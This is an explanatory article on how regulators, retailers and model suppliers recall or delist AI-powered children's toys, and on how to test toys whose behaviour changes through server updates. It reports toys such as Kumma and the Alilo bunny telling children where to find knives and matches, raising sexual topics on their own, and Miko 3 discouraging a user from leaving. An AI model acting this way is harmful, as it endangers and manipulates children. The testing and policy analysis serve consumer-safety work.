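# Recalling and withdrawing unsafe AI consumer products

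## What a recall means for a product whose behaviour can change

A product recall applies to goods that consumers already own. The company tells owners to stop using the product and offers them a repair, a replacement or their money back. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of most household products, publishes the recall notices. One of them, *GBYMIUY Recalls Magnetic Stick Figure Toy Sets*, covers toys with magnets that can injure or kill a child who swallows them. Owners have to take the toys away from children and throw them out. They get a full refund after sending the seller a photograph of the discarded toys.

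This works because the defect doesn't change. Every set in the batch contains the same magnets, and they will be just as dangerous next year. One laboratory test therefore covers the whole batch, a notice can identify the dangerous units by brand and dates of sale, and throwing a set away removes the danger.

Unlike an ordinary toy, an AI toy can behave differently after it is sold. It holds open-ended conversations with a child through a generative language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Most of what determines its behaviour sits on company computers, where the company can alter it at any time. In *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, the trial lawyer Madeline Pendley (2026) describes a grandparent who checks a talking bear carefully and buys it in November. By February it could be a substantially different product without anyone in the house having noticed.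 Software changes can also fix a toy's problems. Kumma, a bear, failed a consumer group's tests in 2025, and its maker had fixed those problems through software by the 2026 tests.

Can a product safety regulator order a recall when the danger lies in behaviour that a company can change remotely after the sale? *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a CPSC staff report that the Commission itself had not reviewed or accepted, lists among its concerns that a system might evolve as it adapts to data and over-the-air updates (changes to a device's software or settings that arrive through its network connection). Speakers at a forum the staff held that year also raised concerns about evaluating such products after an incident. By the time an investigator tests a toy, it may no longer behave as it did when a child was hurt.

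### The parts of a talking toy

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, sent a child's recorded voice to the manufacturer's servers, which picked the best reply from thousands of lines scripted by writers. Given enough time, a tester could have read every line. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy safety report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, treats this fixed set of replies as the main difference from today's AI toys, which compose a new answer each time.

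Take an imaginary bear called Bruno, price $99. A child presses Bruno's paw and asks where bears go in winter.

The microphone picks up the question, and the toy sends the sound over the home wifi to a server, where speech recognition software turns it into text. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3, a small robot, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and then talked about the game even though the user's age was set to five.

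Next, the server combines the child's words with the toy maker's instructions to the model, called a prompt. The toy company FoloToy publishes seven sample prompts in its *Role Configuration* for customers who want to run their own server. One describes a "Companion Bunny" that praises children often and uses language a five-year-old can follow. Another reads, in full, "Compliment me". None of the seven lists a subject that the toy should avoid.

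The server then passes everything to a language model, which usually belongs to another company, the model supplier. FoloToy's software accepts sixteen options, including OpenAI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic. The model writes a reply with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Outsiders know least about the content filters. A filter is a separate check on what the child said or what the model wrote, and it blocks or replaces unsuitable text. The toy maker can write its own filter or use a supplier's. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it offers companies tools for detecting harmful content, but they could not establish whether toy makers are required to use these tools or actually use them. FoloToy's outline of its system includes no separate filtering step.

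Finally, a synthetic voice service turns the approved text into speech, and Bruno plays it. According to FoloToy's *Using Your Own API*, all of the company's toys are only clients, meaning devices that rely on a connected service to do the work. Curio, an American maker, says its toys would be regular plush without wifi. In *ai teddy bears a brief investigation*, a buyer of a $70 bear called Witpaw found that it contained a small, cheap computer with a speaker and a battery, but no hardware capable of running a model.

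Unlike the commercial toys described here, an AI toy can be built so that its model doesn't update without the owner's knowledge. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids*, a guide for hobbyists, describes a toy that runs on a model on the family's own computer, and counts the absence of unannounced updates as an advantage.

### How behaviour changes after the sale

| What changes | Who makes the change | Can the owner see it? | Can a regulator see it? |
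|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, the software on the toy itself | Toy maker | Often, through a light or an app | Yes, if the toy or app shows a version number |
| Instructions to the model | Toy maker; on some toys, the owner | Only the owner's own edits | Only from the maker's records, or by testing again |
| Content filters | Toy maker or an outside supplier | No | Only from company records, or by testing again |
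| A new version of the model, or its retirement | Model supplier | No, unless the toy stops working | Only from the supplier's or maker's records |
| A switch to another model supplier | Toy maker; on some toys, the owner | Sometimes, in an app or privacy policy | Partly, but it has to trust what the maker discloses |
| Memory of the user | The toy's software, from the child's own talk | Partly, where an app shows it | Only by examining that family's toy and account |

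Firmware updates are the easy case. Curio's toys blink purple during an update, and parents manage the process in the app. Each toy also has to receive the update, so one that is switched off keeps its old software until somebody turns it on.

A change of instructions leaves no such trace. According to FoloToy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone running a self-hosted server edits one text file and restarts the service with one command. The toy picks up the new character when it reconnects, which takes a press of a button. Because the change is server-side, nothing on the device is different afterwards. A maker's own servers presumably work in much the same way, but with thousands of toys connected.

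The same file has a line naming the model, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo". The supplier can switch a general name like that to a newer version at any time, without any change to the toy maker's file. When a supplier retires a model, the maker has to choose another or let the toy stop talking. Suppliers can also cut off a customer, as OpenAI did to FoloToy in November 2025 (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*).

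A company can switch suppliers by editing that line and a few beside it, and it can be hard to tell from outside which model a toy is using. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI and Perplexity named only in the fine print of Curio's privacy terms, as companies that may receive a child's data. For Miko 3, neither the product page nor the packaging identified the model. Futurism reported that FoloToy advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models while OpenAI maintained that it had revoked FoloToy's access. PIRG's researchers had asked which model FoloToy was using and with whose permission, but could not settle the matter.

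Owners can make changes too. FoloToy lets them rewrite the prompt and choose a different model and voice through a web app, and Curio's app has a menu for the model and prompt. The presence of these controls doesn't prove that they work. Witpaw's app also had a box for the prompt, but what the buyer typed there had no effect on the bear.

If a toy remembers past conversations, two units of the same model may answer the same question differently after a few months, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other. Curio advertises that its toys learn from conversations and adjust their tone and difficulty to the child. Witpaw's app showed a stored memory and summaries of past chats. FoloToy's server software keeps no earlier exchanges by default, but the operator can set it to keep some, such as the last ten. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it less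 engaging but, as Murray and colleagues point out, also left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up.

A shocking answer does not prove that the product has changed, because randomness or the length of the conversation might explain it. In PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys, the safety filters on two became less reliable as the researchers kept talking, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). To tell a bad update from a fault that was always there, an investigator needs to know exactly which instructions, filters and model were running when the toy gave the answer. That record is not hard to keep. ToyTalk, the research system in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), routinely stores numbered versions of each toy's configuration. Pendley would want test records for every version that materially changed how a toy talks to children.

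### Recall, withdrawal, stop sale, warning and moratorium

Suppose 30,000 Brunos are in children's bedrooms and another 8,000 are in warehouses and shops. In February the maker switches model suppliers, and parents begin to report that Bruno explains how to strike matches.

When an online shop takes down its Bruno listing, this is called a **stop sale**. It prevents new purchases from that shop, but it does nothing about the 30,000 bears already sold, and other shops can carry on selling. Retailers can do this quickly. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported in November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled toys flagged in a watchdog report. By 3 December, Amazon was removing many AI toys and adding safety checks for future ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

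If the maker or an authority removes the 8,000 unsold bears from the supply chain, that is a **withdrawal**. It does not remove the bears already in people's homes.

A **warning** can reach parents who already have the bear, but only if they read it. They learn about the matches, but they have to decide for themselves what to do with the bear, and nobody offers them a refund or other remedy. In the United States, the CPSC issues such warnings when a company won't agree to a recall.

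A **recall** is aimed at the 30,000. Families learn about the danger and get a remedy. Under some laws, a recall can consist of disabling the product.

A **moratorium** is a law that bans making or selling a whole class of product for a fixed number of years. A moratorium on AI toys would stop sales of Bruno and also of a rival bear that has never behaved unsafely, because a legislature does not need proof against any particular toy. It would not, by itself, remove the Brunos already in homes. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that consumer advocates are urging US states to ban AI toys.

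People confuse these measures, and families who already bought the toy tend to lose out. Pendley notes that taking a toy off a website does nothing for a child who has slept with it for six months. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to withdraw certain AI toys until independent testers had examined them. They also asked the companies to notify existing customers and offer refunds. This second request is effectively a recall, and Pendley thinks it deserves far more attention than it gets. Online marketplaces can readily do this because their purchase records show who bought what.

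Bruno's maker has another option that the magnet seller never had. It can rewrite the instructions overnight, and every bear will behave differently the next time it connects, without anyone having to return one. This is corrective action, the broad term for any step a company takes to remove a product hazard, but it doesn't seem right to call it a recall while the owners know nothing about it. Parents never learn that the bear may have taught their child to light matches, a regulator has only the maker's word that the fix works, and the maker could undo it just as easily the next week. The maker could also shut down the server, which would end the hazard in every home at once but leave 30,000 families without a refund for an expensive toy that now works only as an ordinary bear.

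It is also unclear how the notice would identify the affected bears without a batch number, since Bruno's date of manufacture is irrelevant. The dangerous bears are those that connected between the February switch and the repair, including some that left the factory two years earlier. The bear in the cupboard was never dangerous because it did not connect during that time.

### The main regulators

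- **Consumer Product Safety Commission (US):** oversees most household products, toys included, and obtains recalls of those that pose a substantial product hazard, the legal test for ordering one.
- **Federal Trade Commission (US):** polices unfair and deceptive marketing and enforces the children's online privacy law. Two senators urged it to investigate the marketing of AI toys in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).
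- **National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US):** oversees recalls of cars and car equipment.
- **Food and Drug Administration (US):** regulates medical devices, including their software.
- **Market surveillance authorities (EU):** national bodies that check products on sale and can order their withdrawal or recall.
- **Office for Product Safety and Standards (UK):** the national regulator for most consumer products, which works alongside local trading standards officers.

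## Showing that the product is unsafe

Before any of these bodies can act against a toy, somebody has to show that it is dangerous. Murray and colleagues describe the physical test that US rules provide for loose magnets. A magnet that fits inside a cylinder 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide is small enough to swallow, so its strength has to stay under a fixed limit. Two laboratories that test the same magnet should get the same result.

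It is harder to show that Bruno is unsafe. Say a mother reports that the bear explained how to strike a match. An inspector buys a Bruno and asks it the same question, and the bear tells her to ask a grown-up. The mother may still be right, because the answer can depend on chance, the length of the conversation and the software version. The inspector has to repeat the question, hold long conversations and know which version she is testing.

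### The 2025 tests

The best-known tests of AI toys come from PIRG, which bought four toys for its 2025 report. One of them, a $97 plastic robot named Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to be tested. The other three were Curio's Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 (unrelated to xAI's Grok); the $199 Miko 3, for ages 5 to 10; and FoloToy's $99 bear Kumma, which had no stated age range.

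Murray and colleagues asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and also said that they wanted to leave. They asked about inappropriate topics at the start of a conversation and again later in longer ones, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. All the testers were adults, though experts in developmental psychology reviewed the method.

With the user's age set to five, Grok refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects but suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, on the same setting, told the researchers where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma, which had no age setting, listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes advised the user to ask an adult for help.

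Early in a conversation, all three mostly dodged questions on mature topics, although Kumma tended to offer some information first. In long conversations, Grok kept to its limits and wouldn't give the player a weapon even in a game about Norse warriors, while Kumma went on to explain sexual positions and how to tie up a partner. A tester who asked each question only once would have missed Kumma's worst behaviour. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

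Kumma's failures also came from two different models. The bear had the sexual conversations while running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after the researchers switched it to a model from Mistral, a French company. OpenAI's decision to cut off FoloToy could have stopped the first problem and left the second in place. A finding that Kumma is unsafe is therefore too vague for a regulator, who needs to know which configuration was unsafe.

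Some of the other results are hard to classify as failures. When a researcher asked Miko 3 whether she could leave, the robot showed a scared face, covered it with its hands and suggested another activity. Grok readily talked about the glory of dying in battle. All three toys answered questions about whether the Bible really happened, which only some parents would welcome. The risk of telling a child where to find plastic bags also depends on the child's age, since a ten-year-old who asks probably wants a bag, while a three-year-old could suffocate in one.

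### What changed in a year

PIRG re-examined Kumma in December 2025, a month after its report. By then the bear no longer taught users about kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In November 2026 the group published tests of seven toys. The table, based on Murray and colleagues, the December follow-up and Daily Voice, shows three toys that PIRG examined in both years.

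| Toy | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Explicit talk about sex in long conversations; places to find knives, pills and matches. Better by December | Cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as 3 | Sexually explicit answers | Sexually explicit answers again; places to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags |
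| Curio's Grok | Refused most dangerous questions; recorded everything said near it | Still listened whenever it was on |

Kumma improved within weeks, which is good for the families who own one but complicates any case that the product is unsafe. PIRG's transcripts from the autumn were sound evidence about the bear then on sale, but by Christmas they no longer reflected how it behaved. FoloToy made its changes after an internal safety audit, as The National (2025) reported, but OpenAI had also suspended the company in the meantime. An outsider can't tell which change caused the improvement, or whether it would last through another change of supplier.

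Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review of its bunny, and PIRG concluded a year later that any fix had been insufficient. Alilo may have made a repair that later stopped working, made one that never worked in long conversations, or made no repair at all. A person talking to the bunny could not tell which of these had happened.

The worst newcomer in 2026 was the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal. Daily Voice reports that it gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives, explained how to light a match and, like the bunny, became less reliable as the conversation went on. The Ropet robotic pet's failure is much easier to prove. Its maker claims that a setting called Minor Mode stops it taking new photos, but it photographed a researcher while the setting was on. A single photo is enough to refute that claim, without any argument about what counts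 as a bad answer.

Other testers have looked at some of the same products. In December 2025, NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* covered five toys that its reporters had bought, including Miko 3, the Alilo bunny and FoloToy's Sunflower Warmie. Besides sexual talk, the reporters found toys that gave Chinese Communist Party talking points. This will worry many parents, but it is very different from the injuries that product safety regulators usually deal with.

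Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) went further and judged AI toys as a class. The organisation, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Miko 3 and two others, Grem and Bondu, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". In its guidance for parents, Common Sense Media (2026) advised against AI toys for children aged five or under and urged extreme caution for those aged six to twelve. Much of its concern is about child development, privacy and emotional attachment. The assessment is useful to a parent deciding what to buy or a legislator considering a moratorium, but less useful for recalling a particular product.

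### What the toy volunteered and what the tester drew out

A manufacturer's obvious defence is that the tester supplied the harmful words, and sometimes this is true. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The idea came entirely from the tester, and a toy that only records and replays speech would have done the same.

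The result still matters, because a filter on the toy's output ought to catch a sentence like that wherever it came from, and an older brother could easily try the same trick on a four-year-old. The test shows that the toy failed to block a dangerous sentence, but not that it would ever produce one on its own.

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a toy bunny, on sale for toddlers, that gave sexualised responses to questions. In this case the tester chose the subject, but the toy supplied the content.

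Kumma introduced more of the sexual content itself. After some harmless talk about Peppa Pig and dates, a researcher used the word "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several kinds and asked which the user would like to explore. In other conversations, some as long as an hour, it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the researchers had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to raise the subject in the way they did. But a single word, perhaps one picked up at school, could be enough for the bear to start introducing sexual topics.

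Unsafe responses are most alarming when nobody was trying to provoke them. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* (2026) takes its headline from a BBC test in November 2026, in which a toy for three-year-olds responded to a conversation about human reproduction with a self-harm warning. The reply seems to be a safety refusal triggered at the wrong moment. If so, the safeguard itself produced the frightening sentence, and a maker who responds to bad publicity by tightening every filter could cause more replies like it.

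For each unsafe answer, an investigator should record whether the tester or the product raised the subject, and how hard the tester had to push to get the answer. Unprompted failures are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on assumptions about what children ask. Prompted failures still matter, but their weight depends on how likely a child is to say something similar.

### A test that another person can check

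PIRG's method already contains the most important step, which is to ask the same question early and late. An investigator who expects a company to dispute the result would need somewhat more:

1. **Define a failure in advance.** Write down which answers count as unsafe and for what age. Otherwise, it is tempting to decide after reading the transcripts.
2. **Identify the version.** Record the date and time of each conversation, the toy's serial number, its firmware, the app version, the age setting and any model that the toy or app names. The exact time lets a regulator match the conversation to the company's own change records later.
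3. **Record the sound as well as the text.** A transcript made by the toy contains what the software heard, which may differ from what the person said. The company's records can also be thin or temporary. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days. Miko's app gave parents only a summary of activities, and reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour.
4. **Repeat every prompt in a fresh conversation.** Clear the toy's memory or use a new account each time. Ten questions in one conversation are not ten separate trials, because the first answer affects the rest.
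5. **Hold long conversations.** Murray and colleagues tell parents that fifteen minutes isn't enough to test a toy and that an hour is better. Some of these conversations should be about dinosaurs and bedtime, with no attempt to provoke anything.
6. **Retest after every known update, and at regular intervals anyway.** Regular retests can catch server-side changes. Keep some prompts secret, since a maker can block the exact phrases in a published report and leave the underlying fault alone.

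The maker can do much of this testing faster than an outsider. It can write software that simulates a child and sends thousands of typed conversations straight to its server overnight. It also knows which model and filters are running. But some tests have to use real speech and a real toy, because typed tests skip the microphone. Typed tests would not have found Miko 3 mishearing its own name as that of a shooting game.

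### How many conversations are enough?

A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that a family tried AI toys for a week and noticed no worrying remarks.

Let p be the probability that a conversation contains an unsafe answer. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. After n clean conversations, a tester wants to know how high p could be before such a run becomes implausible. The usual convention draws the line at a 5% chance:

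(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a product shows no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the family had twenty conversations with the toy that week (the number is a guess) and saw no misbehavior, the upper bound is 15%. Their experience is consistent with a toy that never misbehaves, but also with one that misbehaves in one conversation out of ten.

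The bound matters more when many children use the toy. If children hold two conversations a day with each of 100,000 toys, and one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, there will be about 200 failures every day. A tester who held 100 conversations with this toy would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean conversations in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures that the bound still allows |
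|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 52,000 |
| 100 | 3% | About 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 20 |

(For ten conversations the table uses the exact formula, because the shortcut overstates the bound at 30%.)

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 conversations without a failure. If each lasts an hour, one person working forty hours a week needs 75 weeks. Consumer groups can't do this by hand for every toy, and a toy might receive dozens of updates before they finish testing it.

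Mortimer reports that 52 British MPs and peers want AI chatbot toys off sale until somebody proves them safe. No number of test conversations can prove that a toy will never give a dangerous answer. Testing can only show that the rate of such answers is probably below some level, and somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. It seems reasonable to demand a far lower rate for answers that encourage a child to jump off a balcony than for awkward remarks about religion. Mortimer also counted at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

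Proving that a product is dangerous takes much less work than proving that it is safe. One well-recorded failure shows that the toy can fail, and a regulator doesn't need 3,000 conversations to establish that. But a single failure doesn't show how often the toy fails. If one of ten test conversations goes badly, the true rate could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 39%, with each limit taken at 95% confidence. If the seriousness of the hazard depends on its frequency, the regulator has to keep testing.

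The same reasoning applies to a repair. Suppose Bruno explains matches in three conversations out of ten, the maker changes the instructions, and the next ten conversations are clean. If the rate were still 30%, ten clean conversations in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so the change probably helped. But the new rate could still be as high as 26%. Clean conversations from before an update don't count towards the new total, because the update in effect makes it a different toy.

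### What the tests leave out

Test conversations do not closely resemble the ones children have with the toy, although the rule of three assumes that they do. Testers invent prompts to find faults, which probably exaggerates how often a typical child would hear something explicit. But testing can also underestimate this, because small children mumble, change the subject, repeat themselves and may talk to a favourite toy for hundreds of hours, and an adult working through a list of questions doesn't reproduce that.

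The companies' own logs would be a better sample than conversations devised by testers. A regulator could ask for a random selection of real conversations and count the failures, which would give a failure rate for actual use. However, officials would be reading what children said in private to their toys. Companies that delete transcripts quickly, as privacy advocates want them to, would also have less to hand over.

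An unsafe answer does not always lead to an injury. If a toy bear explains how to use matches, a child gets burned only if they understand, remember, find some matches and manage to light one. If one in 10,000 of the 200 daily failures in the example above led to a burn, there would be one burn every fifty days. If one in a million did, there would be one about every fourteen years. Nobody knows which fraction is closer to the truth, and talking to the toy for longer won't reveal it.

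When the CPSC tightened its magnet rules in 2022, it could cite an estimated 26,600 people treated in emergency rooms for magnet injuries and at least seven deaths between 2010 and 2021. The public case against AI toys, by contrast, consists mainly of transcripts. Injury records may be slow to reflect harm from these toys, since a doctor treating a burned hand has little reason to ask whether the patient was following a toy's instructions.

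Some of the feared harms may involve no recordable injury. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, told Daily Voice that the long-term effects of AI companions on young children will stay unclear until the first generation raised with them grows up. Emergency room figures won't include a child who becomes too attached to a toy or learns to expect that friends always agree, and even 3,000 polite conversations with a toy wouldn't rule out either harm.

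## Voluntary pauses, model cut-offs and retailer delistings

A company can stop a product without settling any of these questions. A toy maker can halt its own sales without proof of danger, and bad publicity alone may be reason enough. The model supplier is equally free to close the maker's account, and a retailer to take down the listing.

### The Kumma case

PIRG published its first AI toy results in mid-November 2025, as the Christmas shopping season was starting. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies but did not disclose the terms. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma teddy bear, and Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Pulled After Watchdog Finds Sexual, Dangerous Guidance* reported that it also paused its other AI toys during a safety audit. The bear was on sale again less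 than two weeks after PIRG's report.

FoloToy did the audit itself. PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it behaved much better, but the bear was already on sale when the group published that result. If the bear had still been faulty, more families would have bought it before the result came out.

The suspension also made it harder for outsiders to tell which model the bear was using. In November 2025 PIRG could match Kumma's worst answers to particular models, but afterwards it could not identify the model. Kumma's better behaviour in the 2026 tests, which Daily Voice reported, is the best evidence that the pause did some good, or at least that the bad publicity did. But it isn't clear which model produced the better answers, so it isn't clear how the bear would behave if FoloToy changed models again.

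FoloToy put a stop sale on its Kumma bear, which some reporters wrongly called a recall. Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben”*, told Hungarian readers that the bear had been temporarily recalled. But FoloToy does not appear to have offered refunds or asked anyone to send a bear back, so a family that bought one in October still had it in November.

After OpenAI closed the account, those bears may have stopped talking, or FoloToy may have switched them to another supplier, possibly Mistral, whose model had given the instructions for lighting a match. Any later fix on FoloToy's servers would have reached the old bears as well as the new ones, possibly without their owners knowing.

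The repair may not have reached some bears. If an owner runs a private server with a separate account at a model supplier, neither FoloToy's changes to its own servers nor OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy would affect the bear. There are probably few such bears, since most parents don't run servers, but a regulator who wanted every Kumma fixed would have to find them.

### What the model supplier controls

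If Bruno's model supplier reads about the matches and closes the maker's account, all 30,000 bears in children's bedrooms immediately lose that model. A retailer can't do this, and the maker can do it only by acting against its own product.

The effect of a model cut-off may be brief, because Bruno's maker can sign up with another supplier and have the bears talking again the same day, possibly with weaker safeguards. The original supplier can't warn families, because it has no list of who owns a Bruno. It also can't stop shops from selling bears that no longer talk.

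A maker barred by its AI supplier would not have much trouble finding a new one. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa summarises a PIRG investigation from March 2026, in which researchers built chatbots for AI teddy bears in fifteen minutes. The major AI companies asked developers only for an email address and a credit card, so a suspended company could presumably open another account under a different name.

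The same investigation found more than twenty toys running on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI says in its policies that ChatGPT is unsuitable for young children. OpenAI had suspended FoloToy within a day of a widely reported scandal, but four months later many other toys were using its models. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Daily Voice that AI companies let unvetted third parties use their technology in toys and leave safety to them. A supplier would prevent more harm by asking what a product is and who will use it before opening an account than by closing the account after a scandal.

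A toy maker and its AI supplier can also hold back a toy before anyone buys it. Mattel and OpenAI announced a collaboration in 2025. That November, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay expressed concern about what Mattel might release, as quoted in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. It is unclear whether the two companies have delayed a product or, if they have, whether safety was the reason.

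Mattel might have explained its reasoning in its answers to US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who asked the heads of six companies, including Mattel, FoloToy, Miko and Curio, how they protect children from sexual and violent content. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a follow-up letter asking the companies to publish their replies and more information about how they design and test their toys.

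### Three weeks at Amazon, eBay and Walmart

In late 2026, after PIRG published new toy tests in November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled two of the tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). Many others remained on sale. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and nearly 30 on its British site in October. Most came from little-known third-party sellers, according to Verghese's *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Fairplay, 2026).

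Amazon initially told The Guardian only that outside sellers have to comply with the law, and eBay said only that it continually evaluates its policies. On 2 December, nine days after the letter, Amazon announced that brands selling AI toys must now get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight brands whose toys Amazon removed: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol.

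On 3 December Franz was still urging eBay to follow. A day later NBC News reported that eBay was removing AI toys from its marketplaces worldwide. Amazon's removals covered only the United States and Canada (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*), so British parents got more protection from eBay.

Walmart, by contrast, told Giella that its controls block AI-powered or internet-connected toys marketed to children unless they meet its certification requirements, and that it may remove a listing or drop a seller that breaks the rules. In November, Walmart had to pull a toy that PIRG had tested. If the controls were already in place then, they had a gap, because the toy had either passed certification or gone on sale without it.

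Removing a toy from a marketplace is difficult because several sellers can list the same product. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) describes how Amazon took down the listing for a plush bunny that had failed a test by the British group Alliance 4 Children. The bunny was back within 48 hours under another seller, and Amazon had to remove it again.

Age labels create another gap. Many of the listings the coalition examined had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon left AI companions for adults on sale, which is reasonable if adults are the customers, but a seller whose toy fails the new approval process could try calling it a desk companion for adults. Some sellers didn't need to relabel. *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up* (Hale, 2026) reports that a search of the American store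 on 3 December still found AI toys labelled for children.

Amazon also has an insurance requirement, which has attracted less attention. According to *Amazon forces $1M cover on small safety-category sellers from November 2* (Rijo, 2026), small sellers of children's products have needed $1 million of liability cover since 2 November, even if they sell less than $10,000 a month. Sellers based in China must use a particular insurance scheme, whose insurers can turn them down. An insurer that refuses to cover talking bears could therefore keep some of them off Amazon. Insurance might also help a family whose child was hurt, but it doesn't make toys already in homes any safer.

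### Miko's objection

Amazon removed toys with very different safety records. GoLabs' panda had given PIRG a list of places to find knives. Miko told Giella that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails in its 2026 report. Miko added that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks and holds a kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate, which relates to the US children's privacy law.

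This evidence is weaker than Miko suggests. The most consistent of seven toys may still not be safe enough, and a company that designs its own benchmark can choose what to measure. A privacy certificate doesn't show what a robot will say about matches. Still, PIRG found improvements. The Miko 3 protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could turn off its chatbot completely. Amazon hasn't explained how, if at all, it weighed any of this before removing the toy.

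Delisting good and bad toys alike gives makers little reason to improve them, because a company that spends a year fixing its filters loses its listing on the same day as one that did nothing. Pre-approval could correct this by letting the better toys back on sale, but only if makers know what approval requires.

### Comparing the three levers

| | Maker's pause | Supplier's cut-off | Retailer's delisting |
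|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days, in FoloToy's case | One day, in OpenAI's case | From the coalition's letter: nine days for Amazon, eleven for eBay |
| **Toys still on sale** | Stops the maker's own sales; other shops may have stock | No effect | Stops sales at one retailer, sometimes only in certain countries |
| **Toys already in homes** | No effect unless the maker also changes the server | They lose the model at once, but may get another | No effect |
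| **What the public learns** | FoloToy announced an audit | OpenAI confirmed the suspension but not its terms | Amazon announced an approval rule but not its criteria |
| **Duration** | Until the maker decides otherwise; less than two weeks for Kumma | Until the supplier relents or the maker switches | Until the retailer approves the brand |
| **Appeal** | The maker reviews its own decision | The maker can ask the supplier | The seller can ask the retailer |

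Parents who think a toy returned to sale too soon cannot appeal in any of these cases. A maker that disputes a decision has no independent body to appeal to and can only ask the company that made the decision to reconsider.

These measures work best together. For Bruno, the retailers would stop new sales, the supplier would cut off the model, and the maker would write to the 30,000 families and pay refunds. But no one is required to coordinate these steps, and each company may assume that another has dealt with the problem. In the Kumma case, the supplier and the maker both acted, but the families still don't seem to have received refunds.

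### Is faster better?

Speed is the main argument for voluntary action. California and New York have both passed temporary bans on selling certain AI toys, but neither takes effect until after Christmas 2026. Amazon and eBay acted with three weeks of Christmas shopping left. California's ban was due to start on 1 January, which probably made the decision easier, but it doesn't explain why Amazon also removed the toys from its Canadian site or why eBay removed them from its marketplaces worldwide.

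Retailers can also act when nobody can find the maker. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports that the BBC could not establish who made the toy it tested. An authority would struggle to give orders to an unknown company, and a journalist can't ask it to pause. A marketplace can still remove the listing, and it knows which seller it has been paying.

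Amazon removed Alilo's toys within days in response to a coalition of 155 groups and experts, but the evidence had been public for about a year. PIRG's findings about sexually explicit answers from Alilo's bunny were public in December 2025, and Alilo had promised a review. A dangerous toy that attracts no publicity could stay on sale much longer.

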